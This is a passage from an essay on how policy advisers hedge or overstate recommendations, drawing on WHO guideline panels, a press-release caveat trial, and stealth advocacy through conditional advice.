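Authors may also be tempted to overstate their case because they fear being ignored. In *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016), panel members explained why they had issued strong recommendations on weak evidence, against GRADE's guidance. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were worth making, and some worried that nobody would follow them.

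The press studies are more encouraging. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, 53 per cent of the press releases assigned a caveat got news coverage, compared with 56 per cent of the others. The researchers found no evidence that caveats reduced coverage, though the result doesn't rule out a small reduction. But journalists need only an interesting story, while officials have to act on the advice. Hedging probably won't stop an author from getting attention, but it may reduce the chances of getting a law passed by next year.

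Hedges can also protect the author more than the reader. An author who calls a design "merely illustrative" can take credit if it succeeds and deny having proposed it if it fails, and may answer every objection by saying they never endorsed that part. Stating a probability, or what would change the author's mind, makes this harder because it gives critics a claim that could be wrong.

Advocates can use the same wording to hide a recommendation. Pielke's stealth advocate might publish an "option map" with one attractive option and two that no government would consider. Conditional advice makes hiding a recommendation even easier. An author who writes "If AI continues to improve, governments should give digital minds property rights" and is 99 per cent sure that AI will continue to improve is in effect recommending those rights. Giving a probability for the condition, as well as for the advice,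 would help readers distinguish such recommendations from tentative advice.
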